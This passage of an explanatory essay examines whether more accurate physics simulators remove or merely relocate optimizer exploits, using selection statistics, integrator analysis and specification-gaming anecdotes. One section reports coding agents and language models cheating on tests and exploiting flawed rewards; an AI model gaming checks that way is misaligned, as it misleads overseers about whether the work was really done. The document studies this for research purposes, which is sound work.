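# Whether more accurate simulators remove optimizer exploits or only move them

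## What counts as exploiting a simulator, and what is fidelity?

A simulator is a program that computes how a candidate body, controller or design would behave, so that someone can score it without building it. Roboticists rely on simulators because real trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, while a modern simulator can run thousands of virtual robots at once. That speed makes it practical to automate the design work with an optimizer, which is any procedure that generates many candidates and keeps those with the highest scores. Evolutionary algorithms copy and mutate the best candidates of each generation. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller over many trials to make the actions that earned more reward more likely.

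No simulator matches the world exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), warns that a controller can perform very well in simulation just by abusing modelling inaccuracies and odd corner cases, and that running it on a real robot can then be dangerous. An exploit is a candidate, such as this controller, whose high score depends on a simulator error and would vanish in the system being simulated.

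The obvious remedy for exploits is a more accurate simulator. Some people expect greater accuracy to remove exploits. Others expect it to remove the familiar ones and the optimizer to find new ones, an outcome called relocation below. The two groups can easily misunderstand each other because "exploit", "accuracy" and "remove" each have several meanings.

### How a simulator produces a score

*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two layers of software. The physics engine, such as MuJoCo or Bullet, computes how robots and objects move. The simulation platform around it adds scenery, cameras, robot models and benchmark tasks. Most of the problems discussed here start in the engine.

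In a simulator, the state of a virtual walking robot is a list of numbers giving the position, orientation and velocity of every part. The program then repeats a short cycle.

1. The controller reads the state, or simulated sensor readings, and outputs an action, such as a torque for each motor.
2. The contact model works out the forces wherever parts touch the ground or each other. Real surfaces deform, stick and slip. Engines usually substitute something cheaper, e.g. a stiff spring and damper that push two overlapping bodies apart.
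3. The engine combines contact forces, motor forces and gravity into an acceleration for each part.
4. The integrator computes the next positions and velocities from the current ones. The simplest rule, Euler's, is x(t+h) = x(t) + h·v(t) and v(t+h) = v(t) + h·a(t), where x is position, v velocity, a acceleration and h the time step, the slice of simulated time that one update covers.

When the trial ends, a scoring function turns the whole record into one number, such as the distance covered or the total reward.

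Euler's rule treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step, although both change. More elaborate rules, such as Runge-Kutta, evaluate the forces several times per step and follow the true path more closely. Contact is harder to simulate accurately, because a foot moving at 10 metres per second with a time step of 0.01 seconds jumps 10 centimetres between updates. The program may not detect the ground until the foot is already several centimetres inside it. The spring then pushes back with a force based on that depth, which is a force no real floor would exert. A sensible programmer picks a step small enough that this rarely matters for ordinary walking.

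The optimizer, however, receives only the final score. If one candidate walks 20 metres and another covers 20 metres because incorrect contact forces repeatedly throw it forward, the two rank equally as parents for the next generation.

### The gap between two scores

Wong and colleagues give the definition that the rest of the argument needs. For a candidate π and a task score ψ where higher is better, the reality gap is

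G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π),

the simulated score minus the real one. Usage varies. Aljalbout and colleagues reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments, and they call the difference in scores the "performance gap", which they take as an absolute value. The signed version is more useful here because the direction matters. An exploit has a large positive G. A negative G means that the simulator undersells a design that would have worked, and an optimizer will tend to discard it. That is a real loss, but a different one.

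Their measure of the environments themselves averages the disagreement between simulated and real motion over states and actions drawn from the real environment. Errors in poses that only the simulated robot reaches don't count toward that average, so a simulator can score well and still be easy to exploit.

A positive G also does not prove that a candidate is an exploit. Suppose a simulator leaves out air drag and makes every running robot 5% too fast. All the scores are wrong, but the ranking is right, so the optimizer still picks the best candidate. This is why Wong and colleagues ask for both a small gap and a simulator in which the methods that rank highly also rank highly on hardware. They cite navigation experiments by Kadian and colleagues in which the default simulator let a robot slide along walls it had hit. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.603 with sliding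 on and 0.875 after the experimenters tuned the collision response. Sliding presumably helped some controllers much more than others, and an optimizer can select for that uneven help.

There is no sharp line between an exploit and an ordinary simulation error. Simulators rarely model batteries, for instance, but a real battery's voltage drops under load, which reduces motor torque. This omission barely affects a gentle gait. A gait that relies on violent acceleration may lose half its speed on the real robot, and one that needs full torque to stay upright will fall. The same omission can be a small error, a large error or an exploit, depending on how much of the gait's score comes from it.

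### Three kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches its target. A simulator can go wrong in at least three ways, which the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues covers under separate headings, although people often speak of fidelity as a single quantity.

**Numerical resolution** is how accurately the program solves its own equations. Smaller time steps and higher-order integrators improve it but require more computation.

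**The physical model** is the set of equations the program solves. Most robot simulators assume rigid parts and ideal joints, but real links bend and vibrate, and real joints have slack. These simulators also simplify friction and touch, and they usually omit wear, heat and battery sag.

**Calibration** concerns the numbers in the equations: masses, friction coefficients, motor gains. Some are hard to measure, and some drift as the machine ages.

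Improving one kind of fidelity does not improve the others. As the time step shrinks, a sound integrator approaches the exact solution of the model's equations, but that solution is right only if the equations and the numbers in them are right. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives an example. The Incremental Potential Contact method guarantees, under its own assumptions, that simulated soft bodies never pass through each other. It does not determine how stiff a particular sponge is, so someone still has to measure that.

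Errors in one of the three kinds of fidelity can also hide errors in another. An engineer who tunes the friction coefficient until a coarse simulation matches a real robot may have picked a false coefficient that happens to cancel the error from the coarse time step. If so, refining the time step makes the match worse. A report of higher fidelity is therefore incomplete without details of which kind improved and whether the others improved with it.

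Plain programming faults don't fit neatly into these definitions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs and virtual organisms, includes an example from 1997. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They commanded forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score for gentleness on the pilot and plane. Somebody had to fix the arithmetic, since a smaller time step or a better measurement of the cable would not obviously have helped.

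### When the score is wrong and the physics is right

Many famous "cheats" are not simulator exploits. The best example comes from *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), one of the field's founding projects. Sims bred populations of several hundred creatures made of blocks for swimming, walking, jumping and other tasks. The most successful survived, and their virtual genes were copied, combined and mutated to produce the next generation.

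Lehman and colleagues describe Sims's early attempts to evolve walking creatures. He scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some somersaulted on the way down to keep their forward speed.

A rigid tower 10 metres tall that topples without slipping carries its midpoint 5 metres forward. Over ten seconds, that averages 0.5 metres per second without any muscle, and a taller tower would average more. A real wooden tower would fall the same way, so the simulated and real scores agree, G is close to zero, and by the definition above there is no exploit. Even a perfect simulator would have reproduced the falling towers. The solution was to change the test so that each trial began with a period in which the creature could settle and lose its stored energy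 before motion earned any reward.

Sims's project also produced true simulator exploits, including swimmers that twitched small body parts to gain free energy from integration errors. Greater accuracy can help with the swimmers but not with the towers, which the same optimizer produced by exploiting a different fault.

Rewriting a score can also go wrong repeatedly. In a later experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then switched to scoring the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. The new winners were heavy "heads" on long poles that kicked off, tipped over and swung the foot of the pole into the air, gaining nearly tenfold in score without jumping. The flaw was in the measure both times, so although this looks a lot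 like relocation, it isn't evidence about whether better physics removes exploits or moves them.

A single task can have both faults, such as one where a robot must push a peg into a tight hole. *Physical AI* points out that a soft contact model can let the peg slide in where a real one would jam. That is a simulator error, and better contact physics addresses it. The same work describes a success test that credits any insertion reaching the right depth, even one that would not hold in a real fixture. The physics engine may have computed that insertion correctly, in which case the test needs rewriting.

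In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction. They recommend changing what earns reward when the reward is flawed, and repairing the environment when the fault is there. They also call the boundary fuzzy, since reward and environment define the task together. That seems right. Sims, for example, kept the walking task but changed the conditions under which a trial started. We can still test whether low fidelity is to blame by asking whether the same candidate, scored by the same rule, would keep its high score in a flawless simulator. If it would, the fault lies in the objective or the set-up of the trial.

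### Worlds that stand for nothing real

Many simulators, such as video games, have no real counterpart on which to measure ψ_real, so G is missing a term and the definition of an exploit needs a substitute. The natural substitute is the designer's intention, which makes an exploit in a game or virtual world a violation of the physics the designer meant to build.

Some cases are clear. In the game NERO, where players train evolving robots, the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls, which Lehman and colleagues trace to a little-known bug in the game's engine. By contrast, the boat in CoastRunners that Dharna and colleagues describe circled a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared, and outscored human players by about 20% on average without finishing the race. The fault there was in how the game awarded points, not in its physics.

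Others depend on what the designer had in mind. In a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, also described in *AI Finds A Way*, seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to their opponents' shelter. This worked because the program let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. The engine may have computed the consequences of that rule correctly, but the designers had not pictured an agent using it on top of a box.

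For such worlds, one can still define a gap by comparing the candidate's score with the score it would get in the game as intended, and estimate it by fixing the fault and running the candidate again. But intention is a looser standard than measurement, because nobody can calibrate a game against its designer's unstated assumptions, and two designers might disagree about whether box surfing counts as an exploit. Evidence from games is therefore more useful for understanding how optimizers find loopholes than for predicting the effect of a closer match to reality.

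### Three things to measure

The anecdotes show that exploits happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues selected the "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, and a collection of surprises leaves out the runs that surprised nobody. Comparing a rough simulator with an accurate one requires three quantities.

1. **Share.** Of the top candidates by simulated score (say the best 100), what fraction are exploits? The top matters more than the average, because people build the winners.
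2. **Size.** How large is the false part of an exploit's score, i.e. the part that the simulator error supplies? Where other errors are small, G is a fair estimate of it.
3. **Search.** How many candidates must the optimizer try before it reaches the next exploit? Counting hours instead would flatter an accurate simulator merely for being slow.

Real trials are the best way to measure the share, and the most expensive. *Physical AI* suggests a cheap safeguard, which is to replay a sample of accepted behaviours with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or slightly altered contact settings, and discard those that no longer succeed. This could also provide an estimate of the share, but a rough one, because a behaviour that works only when the battery isn't modelled will pass every replay if the replays don't model it either. A legitimate but delicate manoeuvre may also fail a replay,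 since in some physical systems a tiny change at the start grows into a large one.

A more accurate simulator can reduce exploits by one measure while only relocating them by another. Suppose that in a coarse simulator 40 of the top 100 walkers are exploits, each gaining about 3 metres per second from the simulator's error, and that the first appears after 1,000 candidates. In a finer simulator 40 of the top 100 are still exploits, of a new kind, but each gains only 0.2 metres per second and the first takes 50,000 candidates to find. It would be correct to report that the exploits merely moved, based on their share of the top 100, or that the simulator improved greatly, based on their size or the search needed to find them.

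The measures can also mislead in combination. A false gain of 0.2 metres per second is much harder to distinguish from ordinary modelling error than one of 3 metres per second. A laboratory that counts only the exploits its staff notice would therefore record a falling share in this example, although the true share never changed.

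## Why do optimizers end up where the simulator was never checked?

Even if a simulator's errors are small, random and as likely to hurt a candidate as to help it, its highest scores will be too high on average, because a candidate can reach the top by being good, by having an error in its favour, or both. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, and it gets much worse if a few errors are large. Large errors tend to survive in states that nobody has compared with measurements, because engineers usually find and fix the ones in states they did compare.

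### Picking the highest score also picks lucky errors

Write a candidate's simulated score as S = T + E, where T is its true value and E is the simulator's error, which is the same thing as the reality gap G. Assume that T and E both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations σT and σE, and that they are independent. An optimizer draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.54 for ten draws, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million. The winner's score then splits, on average, into two parts:

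- expected true value = m·σT² / √(σT² + σE²)
- expected false part = m·σE² / √(σT² + σE²)

With a million candidates and σT = σE = 1, the winner scores 6.87 on average, and half of that, about 3.44 points, is false. Halving σE to 0.5 cuts the false part to 1.09 and raises the true value from 3.44 to 4.35. The winning score still drops to 5.43, so a laboratory that looked only at scores would think the better simulator had made its designs worse.

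On these assumptions the case for higher fidelity is strong, since halving the error removes more than two-thirds of the false part. Wider search also does no harm, because going from ten candidates to a million in the rougher simulator triples both the false part and the true value.

Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that unbiased estimates are enough to prove it, without assuming bell curves. Ben-Haim (2019) sets out the short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let A be the candidate with the highest score and B the candidate that is truly best. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's score exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's score exceeds B's. Because the estimates are unbiased and the errors don't affect which candidate is B, B's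 excess averages zero, so A's average excess cannot be negative.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average, or by 1.54 with ten options. Real differences between the options reduce this disappointment, because the best option is then chosen more often. The paper overstated this reduction. For three options spaced one point apart, it gave an expected disappointment of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54 after finding an error in their simulation model.

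Errors that all candidates share, such as missing air drag, also reduce the optimizer's curse, because only errors that differ between candidates affect which one the optimizer selects.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for robotics, the simulation optimization bias. Nobody knows a real robot's masses and friction coefficients exactly, so they treat these parameters, ξ, as random. The optimizer adjusts the controller's settings, θ, to get the best average score Ĵ(θ) over k simulators with sampled parameters. The bias is

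b = E[max over θ of Ĵ(θ)] − max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0.

The first term is the best score on the sampled simulators, averaged over all the samples the optimizer might have received. The second is the best average score that one controller could earn over every possible setting. The first is at least as large because the optimizer may fit θ to each sample separately, and it shrinks towards the second as k grows. Their example is a catapult on either Mars or Venus, where the passenger adjusts the spring to keep the flight low without knowing which planet it is. With 30 sampled planets, the bias is still about 0.9 metres.

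They also tested controllers on two real machines, one balancing a ball on a tilting plate and the other a pole on a moving cart. Controllers trained only on the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed every pole trial and all but two of the ball trials. The theory would lead us to expect such failures, but they do not prove exploitation, since a controller can simply be fragile. The theory covers only calibration, because it assumes that the real machine is one of the simulators that could have been sampled. It gives no bound for physics that every sampled simulator leaves out.

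Smith and Winkler recommend treating the scores sceptically. In the bell-curve model, multiplying each score by σT²/(σT² + σE²) lowers the winning score from 6.87 to an unbiased 3.44. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change which option wins, because every score shrinks by the same factor. It also requires knowing how the errors are distributed, and Ben-Haim asks where that information would come from.

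### A rare bug can decide the winner

Simulators also contain faults that greatly raise the scores of a few candidates and don't affect almost all the others. If the better simulator, with σT = 1 and σE = 0.5, had a bug that gave 10 extra points to 1 candidate in 100,000, regardless of merit, about ten of a million candidates would get them. Without the bug, the best score would be around 5.4, so one of those ten would almost always score highest.

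| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one has the bug | Winner's average simulated score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 11.7 | 1.3 |

The simulated score rises with each row of the table, while the true value rises slightly and then collapses. By the last row, the optimizer is choosing only among the ten or so affected candidates, so searching a million candidates yields about as much true value as searching ten.

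Now suppose engineers remove 90% of such bugs, leaving 1 affected candidate in a million. The chance that none turns up among a million candidates is about e⁻¹, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one is present and probably wins. Removing 99% brings the chance down to about 10%, but a search ten times as wide pushes it back to 63%. In general the chance is 1 − e^(−np), where p is the fraction of candidates affected. A repair therefore has to bring p well below 1/n, and whether it was good enough depends on how hard someone later searches. (A more accurate simulator that runs more slowly also lowers n, which costs good candidates as well as bad ones.)

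Shrinking the ordinary error by reducing σE from 0.5 to 0.05 does not help, because p stays the same and a candidate with the bug still scores highest. The usual accuracy figures would not reveal the bug either, because it adds only one ten-thousandth of a point to the average error and raises the error's standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.501. A laboratory that built and measured 1,000 randomly chosen candidates would have a 1% chance of including even one with the bug.

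Scepticism about high scores works better here than in the bell-curve case. Given these numbers, any score above about 6.4 is more likely to come from the bug than from merit, so a laboratory could reasonably reject a design that scores 12 and build one that scores 5. But it would have to know roughly how large and common the bug was, and the same rule would miss a bug worth only 2 points.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens as selection becomes extreme. The paper is about language models trained against a reward model, a learned score meant to predict human approval, but two of its theorems apply to any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. Both theorems describe selection that keeps only the candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit.

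The outcome depends on the error's tail, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the surviving candidates falls back to the average before selection as selection gets stricter. This happens because a very high total of true value and error most likely comes from one very large error. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the survivors' expected true value grows without limit.

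The bug in the table is milder than a heavy-tailed one, where there would always be a bigger bug to find. It is never worth more than 10 points, so searching far beyond a million candidates would slowly improve the winner again, as the optimizer could choose among more affected candidates.

Errors in physics engines could be heavy-tailed, because some of them compound. A fault that adds 1% to a creature's energy at every time step multiplies that energy by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about those models but isn't evidence about contact forces.

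Kwa and colleagues also concede that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. Without it, picking the highest-scoring candidate can lower the expected true value even when the errors follow a bell curve, with no heavy tails. For example, violent motions might gain the most from a simulator's errors and also do the most harm to a real robot, which would give T and E a negative correlation ρ. The winner's expected true value is then m·(σT² + ρσTσE)/σS, where σS is the standard deviation of the scores. With σT = 1, σE = 2 and ρ = −0.75, the winner's expected true value is −0.54 among ten candidates and −1.72 among a million, compared with 0 for a candidate picked at random. The wider search therefore gives a worse result than the narrow one.

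### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

One can still ask how accurate a simulator must be to rule out large false scores altogether. The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, later sharpened. It concerns a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that earns between 0 and 1 in reward at each step. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. The original lemma bounds the difference between the policy's real total V and its simulated total V̂:

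|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ·ε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Here ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward, and ε_T is the largest error in predicting the next state. Half of ε_T is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong states. Both limits must hold in every state and for every policy.

Lobel and Parr's tighter bound is 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)). When γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 100. If the simulator predicts rewards perfectly and misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step, the original lemma allows an error of 99 points, which makes it nearly useless. The tighter bound allows about 50, and no smaller bound can hold in general. For example, a robot that never falls in simulation but has a 1% chance of falling for good at every real step earns 100 in simulation and about 50 in reality. Keeping the error below one point would require misplacing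 no more than about 0.01% of the probability per step.

Using the simulator to choose the policy weakens the guarantee further. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that performs best in simulation can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overestimate the first and underestimate the second.

This form of the lemma suits uncertain outcomes better than ordinary mechanics. If two deterministic simulators place a foot a micrometre apart, their predictions share no probability, so the measured error is as large as possible even though the difference hardly matters. Other versions avoid this problem by using distances between states, but a guarantee for every policy still needs a limit on the error wherever a policy can go.

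Validation usually covers only some of the motions a simulator can produce. A team that checks a walking simulator typically records a robot's ordinary gaits, replays the motor commands in the simulator and averages the difference between the recorded and simulated motion. The states and motions compared in this way are the simulator's validated range. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simulation lemma, a bound on the error in a policy's simulated performance, that starts from error measured under the policy that collected the data. It adds a term for how far the new policy departs from that one. The guarantee is useful for candidates that move much as the recorded robot did, but people run an optimizer to find different motions, and the guarantee weakens as the optimizer moves toward them.

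The validated range can also be tiny. Suppose a simulator is validated on the ordinary walk of a robot with 12 joints, and that walk uses only the slowest fifth of each joint's speed range. The validated speeds then make up about one in 240 million of the possible combinations. Most of the rest would make the robot fall over and score badly, and the simulator may well be right about many of the others. But the optimizer receives no signal when it leaves the validated range, and if it finds a large error in its favour there, its score goes up.

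In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) describe the same mismatch in learned simulators, which are neural networks trained on recorded data to predict the next state. Training reduces the average error over the recorded states, but a policy's false score depends on the errors along the path it takes. They point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found that better average prediction did not necessarily produce better controllers for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot.

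Roboticists suspected something like this well before the recent theory. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues proposed in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models badly. They therefore scored controllers on both performance and how well each was likely to transfer.

### Feldt's aircraft and the path to an exploit

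Robert Feldt's 1997 aircraft-braking experiment, described by Lehman and colleagues, shows how far outside the expected range a winning candidate can be. Feldt was evolving software to stop an incoming aircraft quickly but smoothly after it hooks a cable attached to two drums. The software had to adjust the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

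An engineer checking this simulator would naturally have tried plausible pressures, for which the stored force was presumably correct, rather than a force that would tear the aircraft apart. Evolution selected programs only by Feldt's scoring rule, which scored a force that had rolled over to zero as a very gentle landing, so it could favor programs that commanded such extreme forces. The error was also strongly related to true value, since the commands that would have done the most damage in reality got the best scores.

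The speed also matters, because Feldt had expected evolution to take many generations. In the table above, p was the fraction of randomly drawn candidates with the bug. In practice, the relevant fraction is among the optimizer's own proposals, and it can be much higher than among designs a person would make. A randomly generated control program may easily command an absurd pressure, so Feldt's bug could be very rare in sensible use but common in the first generation.

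Optimizers also build on whatever has already scored well, so they can find some exploits one piece at a time. Suppose a full exploit needs five particular changes, each of which appears in 1 offspring in 1,000. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁵ candidates to get all five at once. If each change raises the score a little on its own and the optimizer keeps it, about 5,000 candidates may be enough. Sims's swimmers, which gained free energy by twitching, seem to have used an exploit of this kind, because slightly faster twitching could produce slightly more speed. By contrast, a bug that doesn't raise the score until all five changes are present may stay hidden for a very long time. The million-candidate arithmetic therefore underestimates how easily optimizers find errors they can exploit gradually, but is roughly right for isolated ones.

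### Do stronger optimizers exploit more?

If search width matters this much, a better optimizer should find more exploits in the same simulator. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) report the best-known test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained reinforcement-learning agents in simulations of traffic control, epidemic policy and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. Each agent learned from a deliberately flawed proxy reward, and they compared its proxy score with its score on the intended reward. They made agents stronger mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and in some cases by training them longer or giving them finer control.

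For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as agents became stronger, and four of those falls were sudden. In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars, and the aim was a short average commute. Smaller networks merged a car onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging car altogether, which raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck.

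Nearly all of this concerns faulty scoring, which better physics would not fix. It applies to simulators only by analogy, but the analogy is close because the optimizer maximizes a single number either way. The sudden falls also resemble the step from 10,000 to 100,000 candidates in the table, where the true value halves although the simulator stays the same. Pan and colleagues did find one true simulator exploit, in which some Riverraid agents, rewarded for surviving without shooting, triggered a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. They do not report that it was more common among larger networks.

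Newer evidence, mostly from language models that write code or act as agents, no longer supports a simple rule. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents on tests they can see and on hidden tests of the same specification. Nearly all the agents do very well on the visible tests. Stronger models' scores drop less on the hidden tests, but no model closes the gap. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that cheating generally became less common as models solved more problems, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 were exceptions, cheating more often on ambiguous problems. *EvilGenie* does not settle whether cheating declines or only moves to harder tasks.

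Other results go the opposite way. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated in only 8% of cases, and only models with 7 to 8 billion cheated substantially. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning. It warns against inferring a general effect of size from such comparisons, because training, prompts and tasks also differ. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), training directly on a flawed reward raised the visible score but did not improve hidden performance, and sometimes worsened it.

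The selection formulas suggest one way to reconcile these findings. A "stronger" optimizer may be better at doing the task properly, which corresponds to a larger σT. Raising σT from 1 to 2 while σE stays at 1 cuts the false part of the top score among a million candidates from 3.44 to 2.17, because good candidates are easier to find. "Stronger" can also mean more pressure on the score, through more trials or more reinforcement learning, which increases n. The *SpecBench* comparison mostly reflects the first meaning and the DeepSeek comparison the second. This is an interpretation, and neither experiment was designed to separate the two.

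For physics simulators, greater optimization pressure seems the bigger worry, because more computing power lets a team try more candidates without making its robot any better at walking. The number of exploits found therefore depends on the optimizer and its budget as well as the simulator. A team that upgrades its simulator and optimizer in the same year cannot tell from that number alone whether greater accuracy helped.

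## Does finer time-stepping or a finer mesh remove exploits?

Engineers can improve a simulator's numerical resolution without changing its physical model. For moving bodies, they use a smaller time step. For solid structures, which programs divide into small pieces called elements, they use a finer mesh, which has smaller elements. Both changes normally reduce the error in a fixed candidate's score. But the error depends on how fast the candidate moves compared with the time step, or how fine its details are compared with the mesh. An optimizer that can propose faster motions or finer details can therefore regain some or all of the false score.

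### How Euler's rule creates energy

Consider a weight on a frictionless spring. Its acceleration is −ω²x, where x is its distance from rest and ω sets how quickly it oscillates (ω = 10 per second is about 1.6 cycles a second). Its energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), which stays constant in a real frictionless system. One step of Euler's rule gives

- x_new = x + hv
- v_new = v − hω²x

Substituting these into the energy gives ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²]. The terms containing xv cancel, which leaves

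E_new = E·(1 + (ωh)²).

The energy grows at every step, regardless of the weight's position or direction of motion. With ω = 10 per second and h = 0.01 seconds, each step adds 1%, so the energy grows about 2.7-fold per simulated second. Halving the step to 0.005 seconds doubles the number of steps but quarters the error in each, so the energy grows about 1.65-fold per simulated second.

For small steps, the growth per second is close to e^(ω²h). An optimizer can therefore offset a halving of the time step h by raising ω by a factor of √2, from 10 to about 14 per second. Because ω is squared, a motion only 10 times as fast cancels a 100-fold reduction in h.

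Friction and limits on the motors can stop this energy gain. If the oscillator has damping ratio ζ (0 means no friction, and 1 means just enough to prevent swinging), the average growth factor per step becomes 1 − 2ζωh + (ωh)², so the motion gains energy only if ωh exceeds 2ζ. With ζ = 0.05, that requires ω above 10 radians per second when h = 0.01, and above 100 radians per second, or about 16 cycles a second, when h = 0.001. If no motor on the robot can shake a limb that fast, the smaller step removes the exploit.

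If the limit is instead on force, so that a muscle can push a body part of mass m with a force of at most F, faster oscillations must also be smaller, and their energy is at most F²/(2mω²). Multiplying by the growth rate ω²h gives a false power of at most F²h/(2m). This doesn't depend on ω, so faster twitching no longer helps, and halving the time step h halves the false power. The optimizer can still recover the lost power by making the moving part lighter or the muscle stronger.

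### Sims's twitching swimmers

Sims's twitching swimmers seem to have exploited numerical errors in much the same way. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors in faster motion, and that the energy from these errors drove the swimmers at unrealistic speeds.

The formula suggests why they twitched small body parts, since the false power rises as m falls. In the system that Sims eventually published, a joint's maximum strength depended on the maximum cross-section of the two parts it connected. A tiny part attached to a large body could therefore have a very strong muscle. If the early version used the same rule, twitching a small part would have been an especially cheap way to collect energy. (Water resistance works against this, as friction does above.)

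This anecdote includes no count of the twitching swimmers and no trial of a smaller time step. It shows that an optimizer can find this error, but not how small a step would have prevented it.

Sims's published system used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg integrator, which estimates its own error and adjusts the step size to match. It typically took between one and five steps for each thirtieth of a second. This blocks the optimizer's easiest response to a finer step, which is to twitch faster, because a faster twitch produces a larger estimated error and therefore a shorter step. Once Sims had patched the known faults, evolution also found realistic ways of moving.

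### A better integrator at the same cost

Semi-implicit Euler, also called symplectic Euler, is an even cheaper repair. It updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity, instead of the old one, to update the position:

- v_new = v − hω²x
- x_new = x + h·v_new

This changes one line of the program and still needs only one force calculation per step. For the frictionless spring, substitution shows that v² + ω²x² − hω²xv stays exactly constant from step to step. When ωh is below 2, this confines position and velocity to an ellipse, so the energy oscillates but cannot keep growing. At ωh = 0.1 the oscillation is about 5%. Above ωh = 2 the curve becomes a hyperbola and the energy grows rapidly, by about 3.5-fold per step at ωh = 2.1.

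The table compares the integrators on a frictionless spring with ω = 10 per second. The last row shows the standard fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which calculates the forces four times per step.

| Integrator | Time step (seconds) | Force calculations per simulated second | Energy after one second, relative to the start | Motions that gain energy without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 0.01 | 100 | 2.70 | All |
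| Euler | 0.005 | 200 | 1.65 | All |
| Euler | 0.0025 | 400 | 1.28 | All |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.01 | 100 | Within about 5% of 1 | ω above 200 per second |
| Runge-Kutta | 0.01 | 400 | Just under 1 | ω above about 283 per second |

With four times as many Euler steps, the energy still grows by 28% every second. Semi-implicit Euler removes this steady growth without adding computation. Runge-Kutta takes as much computation as the finest Euler simulation in the table and loses less than a millionth of the energy per step.

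The remaining fault is also harder for an optimizer to reach. Evolution can build up the exploit through small improvements under Euler's rule, but under semi-implicit Euler there is no steady gain to reward until ωh reaches 2. A programmer can calculate that threshold in advance and forbid bodies that would cross it. Motions beyond it also tend to produce enormous or infinite numbers, which a program can reject.

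This protection is proven here only for a spring with constant stiffness. When a foot hits the ground, a new force switches on partway through a time step, so the ellipse argument no longer holds. Soft robots evolved at Cornell University gained free energy from this kind of contact.

### Soft robots that lengthened their own time step

In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cubes called voxels, usually within a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Some voxels expanded and contracted rhythmically like muscles, while others were passive and either soft or stiff. A robot's basic score was the distance its centre of mass moved during ten cycles of expansion and contraction. Each run bred a population of 30 for 1,000 generations.

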